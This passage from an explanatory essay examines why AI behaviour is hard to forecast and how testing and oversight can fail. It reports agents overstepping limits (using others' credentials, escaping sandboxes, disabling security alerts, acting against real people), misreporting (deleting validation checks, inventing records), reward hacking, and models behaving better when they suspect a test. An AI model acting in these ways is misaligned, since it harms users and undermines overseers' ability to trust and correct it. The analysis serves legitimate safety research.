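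Someone making the same objection could also point out that AlphaGo Zero's rating rose steadily during training, so its designers could have extrapolated from the early part of the curve. Some evidence suggests that language models can be forecast this way too. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's weights before and after reward training. Each layer's weights form a table, and the paper splits the change in that table into simple components, each made from one list of numbers for the rows and one for the columns. For a table of 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, one component takes 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million. The largest component alone accounts for most of the improvement in reasoning, and it changes in a nearly straight line during training. A method called AlphaRL extends that line to reach the final performance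 with fewer training steps.

Extrapolation works when the model is getting better at something it has already begun to learn. On the factory puzzles, the success rate stayed close to zero for hundreds of steps before it jumped, so an early extrapolation would have predicted failure. AlphaGo Zero's overall rating likewise didn't show when it would learn to read ladders. A smooth average can hide abrupt changes in particular skills, and the dangerous skills may be among them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

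### Where "it will win" breaks down

Arbital suggests inferring a system's goal from the consequences of its past actions and predicting similar consequences in future, but several goals can fit the same record. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), an account of the o3 experiments by Højmark and colleagues, cites a program that earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. During training, a prediction that it would get the coin would always have been correct. If the designers then put the coin somewhere else, a program like this competently runs past it. A prediction that a system will win therefore applies to the objective it learned, which may not be the one its designers had in mind.

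The forecast also depends on conditions like those in training. Ratings based on ordinary games would have implied that an opponent weaker than an amateur could never beat KataGo, but the ring attacker won most of its games. The rating formula assumes that strength is a single quantity, so that a player who beats strong opponents also beats weak ones. This assumption fails when an opponent looks for one particular weakness.

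For some tasks, nobody can say what counts as winning until much later. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* cites the theory that the Earth moves round the sun. Ancient critics rejected it because they did not see the slight yearly shift in nearby stars that it implies. Copernicus revived the theory in 1543, but astronomers did not measure the shift until 1838, and his model was less accurate than the one it replaced. Scientists accepted the theory long before the decisive measurement, using judgments that nobody has written down as a scoring rule. Anyone forecasting that an AI system will "win" at science therefore has to specify who will judge that and when.

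Even where success is well defined, chaos sets another limit, because small uncertainties in a chaotic system grow exponentially. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* gives the example of weather simulations, which are useful for several days but after about ten do worse than the historical average for the place and season. If the error in a forecast doubled every day, measurements a thousand times as precise would extend the forecast by only about ten days. A system far more capable than people would still be unable to predict next month's weather, so it is safe to predict much better performance only on tasks that leave room for it.

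### The kinds of failure

People couldn't have predicted that the boat in CoastRunners would circle a lagoon, but they could have noticed that the points didn't depend on finishing the race. When a reward can increase without the intended result, a strong optimizer will probably find a way to increase it, and designers can look for such gaps before training starts. Self-play also leaves weaknesses in situations that both copies of the system misjudge and so never explore. In both cases, people can predict where a failure is likely but not what form it will take.

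OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives some evidence on how well this works for language models. The company turns failures it has seen into fixed tests. For the GPT-6.2 models, these tests cover bypassing restrictions, misleading users, taking improper actions such as exceeding permissions, acting on unauthorized requests from other agents, and breaking OpenAI's written rules for model behavior. Auditor agents with a lot of computing power also look for failures that the tests don't cover. They can change a task and adapt their next attempt to what the model does. They found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, trying to get outside a sealed test environment to recover lost data, and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

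Nearly all of these fit the categories that OpenAI already had, which suggests that the broad kinds of failure are fairly predictable. But people designed the auditors and presumably pointed them at the kinds of trouble they knew about, which weakens the evidence. The specific form a failure takes is still hard to predict. In one case that OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include notifications from a monitoring system and disabled the security alerts. A test for agents that attack security systems might never have covered an agent that disabled alerts because it was trying to follow an instruction.

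### The tendencies that training produces

An AI system that designs another faces the same problem as Deep Blue's programmers. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, it has to approve its successor without knowing exactly what the successor will perceive, compute or do. It has to base that decision on the successor's general properties. Researchers have recently begun to study which properties reward training favors.

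*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait's average changes under natural selection. Its main term is

change in the average trait = Cov(w, s) / w̄

Here s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, w measures how much training favors that answer, w̄ is the average of w, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the favored answers tend to show more of the trait. (A second term covers changes that selection doesn't explain.)

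Suppose half of a model's answers contain the word "wait", and 60% of those are correct, against 40% of the others. Suppose also that one round of training keeps the correct answers and drops the rest, so w is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The covariance between w and the presence of "wait" is 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. Dividing by w̄, which is 0.5, gives 0.10, so the share of answers with "wait" rises by 10 percentage points, to 60%, even though the reward depends only on correctness.

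The researchers first tested this on a very simple policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, trained with GRPO. A hidden quality determined the reward, and the researchers added a trait that was correlated with this quality but had no effect on the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. Developers could use the same calculation to make forecasts by measuring, before a training run begins, which traits go with high reward, though the covariance can change as the model changes.

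Several tendencies often earn the same reward, so selection alone doesn't determine which one will win. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* treats a model as a collection of motivations, each favoring the actions expected to lead to some result. Its prediction depends on how well each motivation does in training and how likely that motivation was to arise in the first place. In the coin game, running right and seeking the coin did equally well, so the outcome depended on how likely each was to arise. The motivations are a way of summarizing behavior, and Redwood's account doesn't claim that anything resembling them exists inside the network.

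### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

In December 2026 Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a more general account, called Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on several training setups. Its main prediction is that spreading a fixed amount of training over more kinds of task favors strategies that work in all of them, including working out what the grader rewards and doing that.

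In a simplified example with invented numbers, a model can earn reward through a habit that works in only one kind of task, such as trying small numbers first in number puzzles, or through reward-seeking, which works in every kind. Each habit starts out 1/100 as common as the model's ordinary behavior, which earns no reward, and reward-seeking starts out one millionth as common. Training consists of 20 units divided equally among the kinds of task, and each unit doubles the weight of whatever earned the reward.

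| Kinds of task | Weight of each habit after training | Weight of reward-seeking after training | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 | Habit, by 10,000 times |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | Habit, by 10 times |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1 | Reward-seeking, by 3 times |
| 20 | 0.02 | 1 | Reward-seeking, by 50 times |

Every unit strengthens reward-seeking, while each habit is strengthened only by its own share of the units. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model of the same question, found that reward-seeking can start out rarer and still dominate if there is enough extra variety. The boundary between the two outcomes was roughly a straight line when starting probability and variety were both plotted on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in starting probability requires multiplying the variety by about the same factor.

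The doubling in the example overstates how easily rare strategies grow. A strategy with a probability of one in a million almost never gets tried, which is why move C wasn't discovered. The more important question is whether reward-seeking is the general strategy that wins. Doing what the developers intended works just as well except in tasks where the grader makes mistakes, so the prediction implies that a small share of badly graded tasks could have a large effect in a varied training run. The growth of reward-seeking in o3 fits the theory, but that experiment didn't test the effect of variety.

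Researchers have found it harder to forecast how far a tendency will spread beyond the training tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* compares two experiments. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code, and to their surprise it became immoral in general. In August 2026 Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, which mostly rewarded cheating. It cheated and hacked readily, but it was no worse than the normal model at refusing to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. When the researchers told it that a grader would score its answers and made the grader visible, it did both.

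The bad behavior spread to everything in the first case and only to graded tasks in the second. Good behavior can spread too. When OpenAI added a small amount of training on traits such as concern for human welfare to a much larger training run, the model improved on dozens of separate evaluations, including ones for deception and reward hacking. So researchers can often say whether training will strengthen or weaken a tendency on similar tasks, but they have mostly relied on experiments to learn how far the effect spreads.

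### Models that suspect a test

Researchers usually settle such questions by experimenting on the finished model, on the assumption that it behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that, in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

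Considering the possibility is not the same as believing it, or as acting differently because of it. But if suspicion does change a model's behavior, a test measures mostly how the model behaves when suspicious:

measured rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose a model behaves badly in 1% of the cases where it suspects a test and 10% of the cases where it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, the measured rate of bad behavior is about 1.4%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of its real work, its actual rate there is 9.1%, more than six times as high.

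Running more of the same tests doesn't help much, because only about 40 of 1,000 cases would show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. If none of the 1,000 went wrong, a reader who ignored suspicion would conclude that the true failure rate was probably below 0.3%. The 40 unsuspecting cases alone support only an upper limit of about 7%.

There is direct evidence that models can behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers edited models' written reasoning. Removing the thought that the situation was a test raised the rate of covert rule-breaking from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting it lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The training meant to reduce this behavior had also made the models mention tests more often, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from models recognizing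 the test.

The bias can also make models look worse than they are. OpenAI found that models that think a lot about how they are being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The company says the gap is partly explained by what models think a test measures. A model that thinks a test measures persistence, for example, might continue past a warning it would normally respect. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking models even where its rates were wrong.

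According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, neither the size nor the direction of that effect on Mythos 5.2's behavior is public. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activations and found that the idea of being tested had affected a real choice in 43% of automated audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. These figures show how often awareness mattered, but not whether it made the model behave better or worse. In its August report, which predates Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had already listed the possibility that such awareness was more common than it believed.

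Evaluators also have to separate a model's tendency to wonder about tests from its ability to recognize one, because a model that never mentions tests might still recognize them. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) measured both in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, using simulations where a model worked as a research assistant inside an AI company and had chances to sabotage safety research. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing that they recognize a test, which would make the problem harder to detect as it becomes more serious.

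The obvious remedy is to make the tests more realistic. OpenAI removes identifying details from real conversations and has a new model continue them from the same point. When the task involves tools, a second language model makes up the tools' responses. Mistakes in those responses can show the model being tested that the setting is artificial, and each generation of models is better at noticing them.

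### Checking results

For some tasks, such as finding proofs and counterexamples that software can confirm, people can check a system's answer instead of predicting it. Checking works well when it is much easier than finding the answer, covers everything that matters, and is complete before the answer has any effect. Dharna and colleagues recommend a similar approach to scientific discovery, with well-defined objectives, rigorous verification and human scientific judgment to filter what AI systems propose.

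Software meets these conditions less well than mathematics does, and scientific theories meet them less well than software. Dwarkesh Podcast compares two nineteenth-century predictions of unseen planets, each made to explain an oddity in a known planet's orbit. The astronomer Le Verrier calculated where a planet disturbing Uranus should be, and observers found Neptune there. Astronomers also proposed a planet called Vulcan to explain Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan does not exist, and the oddity went unexplained until Einstein's general relativity in 1915. Both predictions were sensible, and no check available at the time could have shown which was right.

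A correct result also doesn't show how an agent got it. The agent that cleared a shared storage area did free the space, so it would have passed a check that measured only free space.

### Restricting actions

If a system could cause harm through the actions it takes while pursuing its goal, its operators can limit which tools and networks it can reach. They need to predict which of these any harmful action would require, but not the specific action. This approach suits agents that run code, manage files or test computer security.

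The UK AI Security Institute learned from its own tests how much depends on those limits. It had given agents internet access during a hacking evaluation to give them the tools a real attacker has. In August 2026 it reported that some of them had taken sustained action against real people, beyond anything in their task. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute then paused its riskiest tests, tightened the controls on internet access, began monitoring runs as they happened and reconsidered how it designs the tests. By October it could resume most of them.

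Restrictions have drawbacks, since an agent without internet access is a poorer model of an attacker and a less useful assistant. They can also fail, as when the hide-and-seek players got a ramp through a wall that the simulator should have kept solid. A restriction is therefore more reliable if it depends on a separate system that the agent can't affect.

### Reading a model's reasoning

When a model has to plan a long task in writing, a monitor, usually another AI model, can read its reasoning and stop an action before it happens. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists what monitoring might catch, including mistakes, attempts at unauthorized actions and strategies that nobody approved. Reading the reasoning can reveal a plan that no one would have thought to test for.

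Even a faithful record of a system's reasoning is of limited use for predicting outcomes. AlphaGo's developers could see its estimated chance of winning during the fourth game, but the estimate stayed high for several moves after its mistake. The reasoning depends on the system's own estimates, so it is a poor guide in situations the system misjudges.

Language models pose a further problem, because their written reasoning may leave things out. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. Developers who depend on readable reasoning need to keep measuring whether it is informative and avoid training that makes it less so.

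### Releasing in stages

A developer can let its own staff use a system first, then a limited group of customers, then everyone, and stop if something goes wrong. The developer can then observe the system under real conditions instead of relying on a forecast, which also reduces the problem of models that can recognize a test.

The number of uses at each stage limits how rare a failure that stage is likely to reveal. If a system fails with probability p on each use, the chance of seeing no failure in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. For large n, this chance is 5% when p is about 3/n. So 10,000 uses without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which still allows up to about 300 failures a day at a million uses a day.

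OpenAI describes other gaps in what it learns from its own staff's use of its models. Monitors can miss misbehavior, safeguards that block an action hide what the model would have done next, and researchers use the models differently from other customers. Staged release is a good way to find frequent, visible and reversible failures, but not irreversible ones that happen once in ten million uses. OpenAI uses its auditor agents to look for those instead.

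| Method | Tasks it suits | Tasks it suits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Checking results | Proofs, counterexamples, code with thorough tests | Scientific theories, advice, work with side effects |
| Restricting actions | Agents that run code or manage files | Work that needs open access, advice that people act on |
| Reading reasoning | Long tasks that a model plans in writing | Tasks a model can do without writing out its plan |
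| Staged release | Everyday use, where failures are common and reversible | Rare or irreversible failures |

None of the four works very well for advice on long-term questions, such as a government's economic policy or a company's research strategy. The results take years to appear, and many other causes affect them. There is nothing to restrict, because people carry out the advice themselves. The system's written reasons may persuade people without being the reasons that produced the advice, and a limited trial ends before the consequences arrive. People could accept only advice whose reasons they can judge on their own, but they would then have to reject advice as unfamiliar as Move 37 was to the commentators in Seoul.
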